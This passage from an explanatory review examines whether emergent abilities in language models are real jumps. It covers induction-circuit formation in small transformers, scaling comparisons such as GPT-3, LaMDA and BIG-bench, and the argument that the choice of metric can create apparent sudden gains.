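| 6 | 0.25 | 1.5% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 8 | 0.47 | 10.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 0.75 | 41.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.97 | 91.0% | 100% | 100% |

With all three parts learning, the product takes eight units of time to reach 11% and two more to reach 91%. A part that learns alone rises quickly and then levels off, with no flat start, but when the parts learn together, each also speeds up near the end. Measuring the parts directly would still give an earlier warning, since each is almost half built when the product is at 11%.

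### Taking the circuit apart during training

Singh and colleagues tested this explanation on a two-layer, attention-only transformer. Each prompt contained two images of handwritten characters with random labels, then a third image of one of the two characters. The model had to give that character's label. There were five possible labels, but accuracy settled at about 50% because the model learned to choose between the two in the prompt. Accuracy then rose quickly to 99.99%.

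The researchers repeated the training while "clamping" some activations, which means holding them at the values a working circuit would produce. The network then had to learn only the remaining parts of the circuit.

| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | Shape of the loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Previous-token head | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 steps |
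| Copying | Previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | Closer to a smooth exponential fall |
| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential fall |

These curves broadly match the small model, in which any two parts that learn together produce a jump. Singh and colleagues concluded that three sub-circuits drive the transition. Earlier work had focused on how the circuit finds the right token and treated copying that token to the output as easy.

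A further test, which changed the data, suggests that the sub-circuits are more than a product of the clamping method. Adding more kinds of character slowed the learning of matching but not of copying, while adding more labels slowed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the jump in the full network.

The trained network also had redundant induction heads. Accuracy was around 98% whether the researchers removed the strongest induction head or removed every other head in the second layer. Ablating heads one at a time, as Olsson and colleagues did, can therefore make each head look less important than it is.

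*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) gives a related account in which the parts form in sequence. The model was given eight labelled items and had to label a ninth, with 32 possible labels. Its accuracy first rose slowly from about 1 in 32 to 1 in 8, as it learned to pick any label in the prompt, and then rose abruptly.

In Reddy's simplified equations, *p* is how strongly the first layer attends to the previous token, and *q* is how strongly the second layer uses that information. With *N* labelled items in the prompt, the strength of the match is

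*m* = *q* · *e*ᵖ / (*e*ᵖ + *N*)

and the share of attention that goes to the right label is *e*ᵐ / (*e*ᵐ + 2*N*). For *N* = 8, this share is 5.9% when *p* and *q* are both zero. Raising *p* alone to 4 leaves it there, and raising *q* alone to 4 brings it to 8.9%. Raising both brings it to 67%.

Learning starts in the classifier, the final stage that turns the attention layers' output into a label, because training can't improve any other part at first. If there are *L* labels in total, the initial push on the classifier is proportional to (*L* − *N*) / *L*. As the classifier learns to favour labels in the prompt, the pushes on *p* and *q* grow until both rise rapidly.

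According to the formula, the initial push vanishes when every prompt contains all the labels. When Reddy tested this with a simplified version of the network, only two of six runs learned the in-context solution, and the other four slowly settled on a worse one. The slow phase was therefore useful, although accuracy never rose above 1 in 8 during it. Reddy cautioned that larger models may use other mechanisms, and that common design choices in large language models may make the slow phase unnecessary.

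### Whether the transition is discontinuous

The curves in these accounts are steep but smooth. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, make the stronger claim that part of the circuit can appear discontinuously. They studied a single attention layer that must output the previous token at every position, as the first half of an induction circuit does. They used Bayesian statistics to calculate the most probable attention pattern for a given amount of training data.

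Whether the change is abrupt depends on how the layer turns its raw scores into attention. Standard transformers use the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the exponentials. With softmax and little training data, the most probable pattern spreads attention evenly over the sequence. At about 300 training sequences, the most probable pattern becomes one that focuses attention on the previous token. It switches without passing through anything in between, as in a first-order phase transition.

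With linear attention, which uses the scores without exponentiating them, the layer at first doesn't use the sequence. Attention spread evenly across the tokens then appears through a second-order transition, without a jump, and gradually shifts towards the previous token. Networks trained in the usual way closely matched the theory in both cases.

This complicates the idea that each part of the circuit develops gradually on its own, because here the previous-token half jumps by itself. But Lavie and colleagues' curves compare separate networks trained on different amounts of data, while Singh and colleagues followed the loss step by step during training. The best final solution can change discontinuously with the amount of data even though a single training run moves the weights in small steps.

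Lavie and colleagues argue that the softmax transition gives no advance signal, so nobody could predict it by watching the network. It can be predicted from their formula, though, in which the amount of data required grows roughly as *L* · (ln *L*)² for long sequences of length *L*.

### Several jumps, and jumps that accuracy hides

Copying is the simplest use of context, and learning harder tasks can involve several transitions. Lavie and colleagues cite work by Edelman and colleagues on small transformers trained on random sequences with hidden statistical rules. Those models first ignored the context, then used the frequencies of single tokens in it, and finally the frequencies of token pairs.

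Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, found a similar progression in a task where the model can't copy the answer. Each of three hidden tasks assigned its own labels to the same 64 kinds of item. The prompt gave four labelled examples from one task and then a new item, so the model had to infer the task. A two-layer transformer with one head per layer went through three plateaus:

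| Accuracy | What the circuit uses |
|---|---|
| 30–40% | The new item only |
| About 75% | The new item and the labels in the prompt |
| 100% | The new item and the pairing of items with labels |

The labels help even without their pairings, because they can rule out answers. Consider a version with two tasks, *K* items and *K* labels, in which the tasks never agree and each task uses every label once. The new item has one candidate label from each task. It isn't among the examples, so its correct label isn't either. If one candidate appears there, the other must be right. With four examples, this happens with probability 4/(*K* − 1), and otherwise the model has to guess between the two. The expected accuracy is 79% for eight items, 63% for 16 and 56% for 32. Minegishi and colleagues measured accuracy that matched the theory almost perfectly. With many items, the middle circuit is barely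 more accurate than guessing, and in the main experiment models with 128 or more kinds of item skipped that plateau.

The middle circuit may also explain why random outputs in a prompt barely hurt the performance of the models that Min and colleagues tested. Minegishi and colleagues found that accuracy on prompts with labels shuffled among the examples rose at about the time the middle circuit formed.

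The jumps in accuracy faded when each layer had two attention heads. One head kept ignoring the context while the other learned to use it, and overall accuracy rose smoothly. Measurements of attention inside the model still shifted markedly, so an abrupt internal change can occur even when accuracy rises smoothly.

*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of axis matters. The researchers trained a four-layer transformer on facts such as "*kb* = *i*" from small algebraic systems called groups, which include the arithmetic of clock hours. The letters changed meaning in every sequence, so the model had to work out the system from the facts in the prompt. For a stricter test, they left both the fact being tested and its reversed form out of the prompt.

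Accuracy on these questions stayed low early in training and then rose abruptly, but in the finished model it improved steadily with the number of facts in the prompt. The finished model used several strategies besides copying, such as recognising the element that leaves others unchanged and ruling out answers that other facts had already used. The abrupt rise doesn't show which strategy the model learned first. Accuracy is also a threshold metric, so the probability of the correct answer would be better evidence of how sudden the change was.

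### General rules and hidden progress

A sudden improvement on one task might come from learning something that many tasks need. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2025) includes this idea in its definition of an emergent capability, which requires a discontinuous improvement on one task, simultaneous improvements on others, and evidence that the model has just learned a general rule behind the data.

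The researchers trained a transformer on an artificial language with a grammar and limits on which words can go together, so that a man can walk but a telephone can't. The model also had to unscramble sentences and write sentences around given words. Its performance on these narrower tasks began to improve suddenly once it had learned the grammar and which words can go together. The researchers tracked several metrics, including per-token accuracy and exact match, to guard against scoring artefacts.

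They explained the timing with percolation, the merging of scattered links that Park and colleagues also invoked. The nodes are things, such as "man", and properties, such as "walk", and the links are the valid combinations. Their language had ten separate classes, each with 90 things and 1,800 properties. If such a graph is random, a large cluster appears when the number of links reaches about the square root of the number of things times the number of properties, which is √(90 × 1,800), or about 400. Each class had 24,300 valid combinations, so the cluster would form when the model had learned fewer than 2% of them.

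Percolation suits this task better than it suits graph tracing on a grid, because random sentences reveal scattered links. Lubana and colleagues report that their percolation model predicts how the transition moves when they change the data, which is stronger support than a resemblance between curves.

Progress also builds up while accuracy stays flat in a parity task. The model must say whether the number of ones among certain hidden positions in a string of bits is odd or even. A model that knows all but one of those positions still scores 50% on random strings, because the remaining bit can reverse the answer. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that the network's weights gradually picked out the relevant positions while accuracy was still at 50%.

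The other case is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer performed modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. They then measured how far the network had developed that algorithm during training, and these measures improved well before accuracy on new problems did. They could design the measures only after they had understood the finished network.

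### What a mechanism adds, and the gap to large models

An all-or-nothing score could make a gradual improvement look abrupt, but it wouldn't explain why blending neighbouring keys lets a one-layer model make the jump, or why a training set with more labels delays the jump by slowing one sub-circuit and not another. An account of the mechanism predicts both results. These interventions support the claim that the jump reflects a change inside the model, but they don't settle whether that change is itself sudden, since in the three-part product a slow build-up comes before the fast phase.

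Most of the causal evidence comes from networks with a few layers, often trained on tasks where learning a single circuit takes the network from guessing to a nearly perfect score. A large language model learns many skills at once, and its overall loss can stay smooth if their transitions come at different times. The bump that Olsson and colleagues found in their large models came 1–2% of the way through training, so it can't account for abilities that appear later.

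Minegishi and colleagues looked for the circuits from their small network in GPT2-XL, a 48-layer language model. As in the small network, early layers tended to link each example with its label, and later layers attended more to the labels. But the researchers examined only the finished model, so they couldn't tell whether those patterns had appeared abruptly. Testing that would require closely spaced snapshots of a large model during training, and showing what caused any jump would require interventions on the same model, such as clamping.

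## Sudden gains as models grow larger

The public debate about sudden gains began with comparisons between models of different sizes. When performance is plotted against model size, each point is a separately trained model, so researchers can't watch a circuit form between points, as they can with snapshots of a single training run.

The debate takes its terms from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022). In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, they called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a graph, performance stays close to chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance. They compared this to a phase transition and concluded that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models.

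The definition does not limit the range of model sizes over which an ability may emerge. An ability that is absent at 7 billion weights and present at 280 billion counts as emergent whether it appears suddenly or gradually between those sizes, and training a model of intermediate size could change that classification.

Wei and colleagues used published results instead of training their own models. They took these mainly from OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and plotted them against training computation, measured in FLOPs (the number of arithmetic operations the training took). For the models they list, this comes to about six operations per weight for each token of training text.

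Other researchers have used "emergent" more loosely. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites studies that call an ability, such as reasoning by analogy, emergent simply because nobody explicitly trained the model for it. An ability can be emergent in this sense whether it improves suddenly or gradually as models grow.

### Arithmetic, general knowledge and chain of thought

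One of the clearest sudden gains is on a test that mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. The model has to write out the answer, so guessing almost never works. Scores stayed close to zero across the eight GPT-3 models until the one with 13 billion weights, and across the thirteen LaMDA models until the one with 68 billion. LaMDA's 29-billion-weight model was trained with as much computation as the first GPT-3 model to succeed, yet it still scored near zero, so computation alone doesn't determine when the ability appears.

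The reported threshold is also only the scale at which scores first rise above chance, and most of the improvement may come at larger scales. On three-digit addition, most of GPT-3's gain came above the threshold, between its two largest models.

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, including law, history and mathematics, on which guessing scores 25%. Models trained with about 10²² FLOPs or less did no better than guessing on average across the subjects, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did substantially better. Scores jumped most in the humanities and social sciences and least in science and mathematics. But Wei and colleagues list only four Gopher and four Chinchilla models. The second-largest in each family has about 7 billion weights and scored around 25%, so the whole rise in each family comes from its largest model.

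The third case is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples include intermediate reasoning steps and the model writes out its own steps before answering. Among LaMDA models, only those with at least 68 billion weights did better on mathematical word problems with this method than with ordinary examples. The family had only one larger model, with 137 billion weights, so at most two model sizes show the benefit.

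Wei and colleagues call a technique emergent if it has no effect, or does harm, until models are large enough. The baseline is therefore the same model's score under an ordinary prompt rather than chance, and the effect is measured as the gap between two curves that both change with size. Instruction tuning, which trains a model further on tasks phrased as instructions, followed the same pattern. It hurt performance at 8 billion weights or fewer and helped at around 100 billion.

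The next table shows the gap between the models on either side of each reported threshold. The last column gives the ratio of their training computation, based on figures from Wei and colleagues.

| Test | Family | Largest model near chance | Smallest model above it | Increase in computation between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 1.9-fold |
| Arithmetic | LaMDA | 29 billion | 68 billion | 5.2-fold |
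| MMLU | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 175 billion | 14-fold |
| MMLU | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 280 billion | 43-fold |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 7.1 billion | 70 billion | 66-fold |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 62 billion | 540 billion | 8.7-fold |

Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed it at every size when given one example, and Brown and colleagues suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. PaLM later rose above chance without the architectural change they had proposed. A flat curve up to the largest available model is therefore poor evidence that larger models of the same kind would also fail.

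### Breakthroughs on BIG-bench

BIG-bench is a suite of more than 200 tests contributed by researchers from many institutions. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) explains that the suite's creators used two measures, "linearity" and "breakthroughness", to describe how performance grew with model size. Breakthroughness is high when performance jumps at a particular scale, as it did on tasks such as spotting figures of speech, identifying chemical elements and doing arithmetic with modified rules. The creators also noticed that the jumps disappeared when they used scores that give partial credit, which was an early version of the scoring critique.

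Berti and colleagues work through a measure of this type from a later analysis of BIG-bench, which divides the difference between the best and worst results by the median difference between models adjacent in size. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, the median step is 10, and the measure is 85/10, or 8.5. An even rise across four models would give 3.

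Such a score depends heavily on which models happen to exist. Suppose someone trains two more models between the last two, and they score 40% and 65%. The median step becomes 20 and the result falls to 4.25, slightly below the 5 that an even rise through six points would give. If someone instead added several small models that all score about 5%, the median step would shrink towards zero and the result would grow without limit, even though these models would add no information about the jump.

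Wei and colleagues sorted the tasks by eye instead. Two of them went through 210 BIG-bench tasks and agreed on which to call emergent. Their lists contain the following numbers of tasks:

| How performance changed with scale | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Improved smoothly | 58 |
| Near chance until the largest GPT-3 or LaMDA model | 25 |
| Near chance until a PaLM model | 42 |
| Near chance for every model | 45 |
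| Anything else, such as too noisy or unrelated to size | 40 |

By this count, about a third of the tasks were emergent and more than a quarter improved smoothly. The sorting doesn't always match the breakthrough measure. Identifying chemical elements, a breakthrough task in the BIG-bench paper, is on the smooth list.

Wei and colleagues found no clear pattern in the kinds of task on which performance jumped. The labels with the highest share of emergent tasks were analogical reasoning, word-sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. Arithmetic and mathematics had a fairly low share, which surprised them because some of the first examples of emergence had come from arithmetic. Most labels covered fewer than twenty tasks, so classifying a few tasks differently could have changed the ranking.

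### What widely spaced models and small tests can hide

The 43-fold gap in computation between two of the Gopher models is wide enough to make a gradual rise look sudden. Suppose that an ability follows an S-shaped curve and takes a 21-fold increase in computation to climb from 10% to 90% of its final level. If that climb is centered in the gap, the model below the gap reaches 6% of the final level and the model above it reaches 94%. The graph would then show a single leap, and readers couldn't tell from the data whether the ability had really risen suddenly. LaMDA's models were closer together in computation, so its arithmetic curve is better evidence of a fast rise than either family's MMLU curve.

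Small tests can lengthen the flat part of the curve. One of the emergent BIG-bench tasks, on logical arguments, has only 32 questions, and Wei and colleagues warned that this might add noise. On a multiple-choice test of that length with four options, a model that guesses will typically score about 8 points above or below 25%, enough to hide a slow climb to 30%. If the model has to write an exact answer and succeeds 2% of the time, it has a 52% chance of getting all 32 questions wrong and scoring zero, the same as a model with no ability. An average over 57 subjects is much less affected by this problem.

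The graphs by Wei and colleagues plot computation on a logarithmic axis, which adds to the impression of sharpness, and a Better Programming blog post, *There are no “emergent abilities” in LLMs*, objects to this. But a linear axis wouldn't reveal a smooth rise either. It would put seven of the eight GPT-3 models in the first 7.4% of the width and the eighth at the far end. The line between the last two would look straight because there is no data along it.

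### Thresholds that moved

The model size at which an ability appears varies in Wei and colleagues' own examples, and they did not claim it was fixed. The 62-billion-weight PaLM model did better than chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, and LaMDA, with 137 billion, did not. It had also used less training computation than either. Wei and colleagues suggested better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons. Chinchilla rose above chance on MMLU with a quarter as many weights as Gopher, because DeepMind had trained it on about four times as much text.

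Thresholds also fell as researchers learned how to produce an ability. Instruction tuning at first seemed to need a model with 68 billion weights. A different architecture then achieved similar behaviour with 11 billion, and OpenAI's InstructGPT, which learned from human feedback, did so with 1.3 billion. The thresholds in the table therefore apply to particular model families trained between 2020 and 2022, and are a poor guide to what a model of the same size can do now.

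Whether an ability counts as emergent can depend on the model family and the version of the test, as with TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Its creators chose questions that GPT-3 models got wrong, and no GPT-3 model beat chance. The largest Gopher model beat chance by more than 20 points, so Wei and colleagues counted the ability as emergent. But they listed the BIG-bench version of the test among the tasks on which performance didn't correlate with model size.

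### Thousands of open models

Sharp transitions should be visible in a large sample of models if they are a general consequence of size. A 2025 study by Kun Sun and Rong Wang, described by Berti and colleagues, found none that met the 2022 definition on any of twelve benchmarks. The study used results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models whose weights anyone can download, and covered 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. Performance changed continuously with size, often in waves. Gains became unpredictable beyond about 7 billion weights on the easier benchmarks and about 84 billion on the harder ones, and on three of the harder ones performance then declined. Sun and Wang called this pattern "gradual emergent abilities".

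The study is a useful corrective to conclusions drawn from a few famous models, but its method would have made sharp transitions hard to find. The problem is clear in an earlier preprint on the six easier benchmarks, *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs* (Sun, Wang and Søgaard, 2024), which fitted a smooth function of model size to the pooled scores. A smooth function can't contain a discontinuity, so the method partly determined the finding that performance changes continuously.

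Sun and colleagues also plotted both size and score on logarithmic scales, so a rise from 1% to 10% looks as tall as one from 10% to 100%. A curve that is straight on those axes is flat and then steep when only size is logarithmic, as in the graphs by Wei and colleagues. The nearly straight lines that Sun and colleagues found for grade-school mathematics and for Winogrande, a test of common sense, therefore don't contradict the earlier graphs. They wrote that none of their curves had a flat start, but they also reported no increase on MMLU until models reached about 1.3 billion weights.

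Pooling different model families can hide jumps even when every family has one. For example, four families might each stay at 25% and then jump to 65%, one at 1 billion weights and the others at 3, 10 and 30 billion. Their average would climb in steps of only 10 points, and with more families the steps would be smaller still. Sun and colleagues did allow for differences between architectures, but their formula only moves a family's whole curve up or down, so it doesn't let the jump come at a different size in each family.

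The plot is also harder to interpret because its horizontal axis shows the number of weights, not the amount of training. A fifth of the models had between 6.53 and 6.65 billion weights, and models of nearly the same size can differ greatly in how much text they were trained on. Over half of the models used the Llama architecture. Many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned versions of the same base model, so the number of independent training runs is much smaller than the number of entries.

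Four-fifths of the models also had fewer than 12.9 billion weights, so there were few models in the size range where most of the 2022 thresholds lay. The declines among the largest models may reflect which few models of that size people submitted more than any harm from size itself. Gopher, Chinchilla and LaMDA, which supplied many of the original curves, were never released for download, and Sun and colleagues list them among the closed models that the leaderboard largely leaves out. The newer version of the leaderboard stopped taking submissions in March 2025. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the leaderboard's creators considered its six benchmarks obsolete because they didn't assess models' growing reasoning and agentic abilities.

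## How the choice of score can produce a jump

The BIG-bench paper had reported that some of its jumps disappeared when answers received partial credit. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) developed this observation into a general argument and tested it. The paper proposed that a model family's error rate per token falls steadily with size, and that certain scores turn this steady improvement into a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb. Testing small models on too few questions to catch rare successes exaggerates the effect, as does testing too few large models.

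### From log loss to exact match

The argument starts from log loss. Suppose that a model family's loss per token falls as a power law in size:

loss = (*N*/*c*)^α

Here *N* is the number of weights, *c* is a positive constant and α is negative. Schaeffer and colleagues chose this formula for illustration, and any smoothly falling loss would work. The probability that the model assigns to the correct token is *p* = e^(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1 as *N* grows.

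Now suppose that the correct answer is *L* tokens long and the score is exact match. If the model gets each token right or wrong independently of the others, its chance of a fully correct answer is

accuracy ≈ *p*ᴸ

Token edit distance is a gentler score. It counts the tokens one would have to replace, add or delete to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If the model's only mistakes are wrong tokens, the expected distance is *L*(1 − *p*), a straight line in *p*. For a five-token answer, the two scores compare as follows:

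| Probability per token | Log loss per token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 3.1% | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 16.8% | 1.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 32.8% | 1.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 59.0% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 95.1% | 0.05 |

A model that gets half of the tokens right scores close to zero on exact match. Raising per-token accuracy *p* by one percentage point adds about 0.3 points to the exact-match score near *p* = 0.5 and about 3.3 points near *p* = 0.9. The curve is still smooth, so the formula explains steep rises but not true discontinuities.

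On three-digit addition, the three largest GPT-3 models scored 0.90%, 8.40% and 80.4%, and the gain per doubling of size was larger in the second step than in the first. If every answer had three digits and errors in each digit were independent, accuracy per digit would be the cube root of each score: 21%, 44% and 93%. The gain in accuracy per digit would then fall from about 24 points per doubling to about 13. Some sums have four digits, but assuming four gives the same pattern. So the acceleration could come entirely from the scoring, though accuracy per digit would still have more than quadrupled.

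Accuracy on *L* tokens is e^(−*L* · loss), so under the power law a longer answer has the same effect as a smaller model. On a logarithmic axis of model size, the whole curve moves to the right by a factor of *L*^(1/|α|) and keeps its shape. If the loss halves with each tenfold increase in size, a five-token answer needs a model about 210 times as large as a one-token answer does for the same accuracy. The longer flat stretch makes the climb look more sudden, but the climb is no steeper. Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, derive a bound with the same factor for answers with several separate fields.

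The first premise, that the loss on a task's answers falls smoothly, is less certain than the algebra. Schaeffer and colleagues support it with scaling laws, which describe loss averaged over large test sets. Such an average can fall smoothly while the loss on one small task stays flat and then drops. Testing the premise for a particular task requires measuring the loss on that task's answers.

### When errors are not independent

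Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. They defend it as an approximation that gives curves of the right general shape.

The formula hardly needs the assumption for a single question. If the software draws each token in proportion to its probability, the chance of producing the exact answer is the product of the probabilities of each correct token, given the correct tokens before it. But the formula can be far off when it uses accuracy averaged over questions. Suppose that answers are five tokens long, and that a model gets every token right on half of the questions and has a 0.4 chance of getting each token right on the other half. Its average accuracy per token is 0.7, so the formula predicts 17% exact match, but the true figure is just over 50%.

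A model with 80% accuracy on each of five tokens could have an exact-match score anywhere from 0% to 80%, depending on how its errors cluster. At 80%, it gets each answer entirely right or entirely wrong, as might happen if it either had a working method for carrying digits or had none. Exact match then equals per-token accuracy, so any jump in exact match is also a jump in per-token accuracy. The expected number of wrong tokens is 1.0 in every case, because it doesn't depend on how errors cluster.

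There is some evidence that models become less accurate per step during longer tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing fifteen turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have been 86%.

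Accuracy per step fell as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the models' earlier answers to contain more or fewer mistakes. Accuracy fell somewhat even when the earlier answers were all correct, and it fell further when they contained errors. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this further drop.

The two causes affect *p*ᴸ differently. If accuracy falls at later steps even when every earlier step was correct, perfect runs are rarer than first-step accuracy would predict. Mistakes that follow earlier mistakes don't reduce the number of perfect runs, because those runs have already failed, but they lower the average accuracy per step. Using that average as *p* therefore underestimates how often a model completes a perfect run.

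### GPT-3's arithmetic, scored again

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the argument on the GPT-3 family, including versions tuned to follow instructions. They gave the models two worked examples and asked them to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit ones. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy stayed flat and then rose steeply as model size increased. When they scored the same outputs with token edit distance, performance improved smoothly with size. The distance also grew roughly in proportion to the length of the answer, as the formula predicts.

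They then generated more test questions to detect rare correct answers. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.2, for example, should get a five-token answer right only about once in 3,000 attempts. On the larger tests, every model beat chance on both tasks, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer.

This second result counts against the strict reading of the 2022 definition, in which smaller models lack the ability altogether. It doesn't change the shape of the accuracy curve, though, because a tenfold improvement from one success in 3,000 to one in 300 is invisible on a graph running from 0% to 100%.

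The evidence that edit distance changes smoothly comes from only four models, the ones OpenAI offered at the time, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights. The largest has 26 times as many weights as the next largest, and the 13-billion-weight model, where the original jump began, is missing. A gap that wide could hide an abrupt change in edit distance as easily as it could make a gradual change in accuracy look abrupt.

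Token edit distance also has a small threshold, because each token counts as either right or wrong. In some of the tests, the software always chose the most probable token, so the correct digit could gain probability for a long time without improving the score, until it became more probable than every other token. Averaging over many questions smooths out these sudden changes, but scoring by the log probability of the correct answer would avoid them.

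### Where the BIG-bench jumps occur

Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned that if jumps came from the models, they should appear under any sensible score. They searched BIG-bench's published results with the breakthrough measure that Berti and colleagues describe, and found possible jumps under at most 5 of the suite's 39 preferred metrics. In Jason Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent tasks, jumps appeared under only four metrics. Two of these, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple-choice grade gives 1 if the model puts the most probability on the right option and 0 otherwise.

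The argument predicts that concentration, but the figure should be compared with the share of all BIG-bench results that used those two metrics. If that share were nine-tenths, about nine-tenths of the jumps would fall under those metrics even if scoring made no difference.

Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct test on Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs were public. They took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade had jumped and rescored the outputs with the Brier score. For a question with two possible outcomes, this is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave to the correct outcome, so lower is better.

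| Probability on the right option | Multiple-choice grade | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.09 |

LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score. This is stronger evidence than the number of metrics that show jumps, because the model family and tasks stayed the same and only the score changed.

However, a benchmark score averages many questions, so a threshold in how each question is graded can make the average jump only if many questions cross that threshold at about the same model size.

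With more than two options, the grade also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 is marked correct if the three wrong answers get 0.2 each, but incorrect if one of them gets 0.5. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues identified this as a reason such scores are hard to forecast.

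Chance could produce some jumps too. Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families in BIG-bench. They put the number of combinations at around a million, though these figures multiply to 88,000. Even if noise produced an apparent jump in only one in a thousand of those 88,000 combinations, there would be 88 such jumps.

### Jumps made on purpose

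In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues looked for scores that would make abilities seem to appear suddenly in image models, where they knew of no reports of such jumps.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes an experiment in which small networks were trained to compress photographs and reconstruct them. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the score was instead the number of images whose error was below a chosen cut-off, it stayed low and then rose sharply.

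The other cases used groups of images. A family of networks that read handwritten digits improved gradually with size when scored on one digit at a time. When the score required every digit in a group to be right, the same family appeared to acquire the ability suddenly. A network with 80% accuracy per digit gets all ten digits in a group right 11% of the time, and one with 98% accuracy does so 82% of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent, which is a safe assumption because the images in a group are unrelated. Transformers that classified handwritten characters showed the same pattern.

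These experiments prove that a score can turn smooth progress into a jump, but they can't show that the published jumps in language models arose this way. The evidence on that question comes from rescoring the outputs of GPT-3 and LaMDA.

Alpay and Alakkad found a similar contrast in more recent language models. They gave the models problems whose answers had several fields and scored each answer in two ways. Exact match stayed near zero until a single model in their panel succeeded, while the graded score rose smoothly across the panel.

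### How much the argument claims

Schaeffer and colleagues stated their conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. In the preprint of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, they called metric choice "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. Schaeffer also said in an article by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". In the conference version, the team changed the preprint's phrase to "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and stressed in the limitations section that language models may still have real ones.

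Their evidence supports the conference version by showing that the scoring could account for several well-known jumps. It doesn't rule out that some abilities appear suddenly, and Barez and colleagues conclude that metric choice explains some reported cases but not all.

The paper also discusses two other explanations that are compatible with its own. Caballero and colleagues proposed that performance follows a power law with breaks, in which case the change of slope is real. Michaud and colleagues proposed that models learn many small, separate skills, and that larger models have room for more of them. A task that needs several of these skills would become possible only once a model had all of them. Success would then be all-or-nothing, as it is with exact match, but because of the task rather than the grading.

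### When the pass mark is what matters

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts the mathematics but doesn't accept that it makes every jump in score a mirage. In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, he compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height grows steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply.

Suppose the athlete's jumps vary around their average with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. The athlete then clears the 100-centimetre hurdle 2% of the time with an average jump of 90 centimetres, 50% with an average of 100, and 98% with an average of 110. A coach who measured each jump's height would see steady progress. A race official who noted only whether the athlete cleared the hurdle would see rare successes become almost constant, and both observations would be accurate.

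Barak's main point is that many real tasks resemble the hurdle, especially those requiring a long chain of reasoning in which one wrong step ruins the result. Jason Wei, lead author of the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, argues similarly in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has no use for 37.

People who build AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, often need every step to succeed. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends scoring agents by their chance of succeeding on all of *k* attempts. An agent that rebooks a flight correctly 70% of the time succeeds three times in a row 34.3% of the time. This is the same *p*ᴸ formula, chosen deliberately because it measures reliability.

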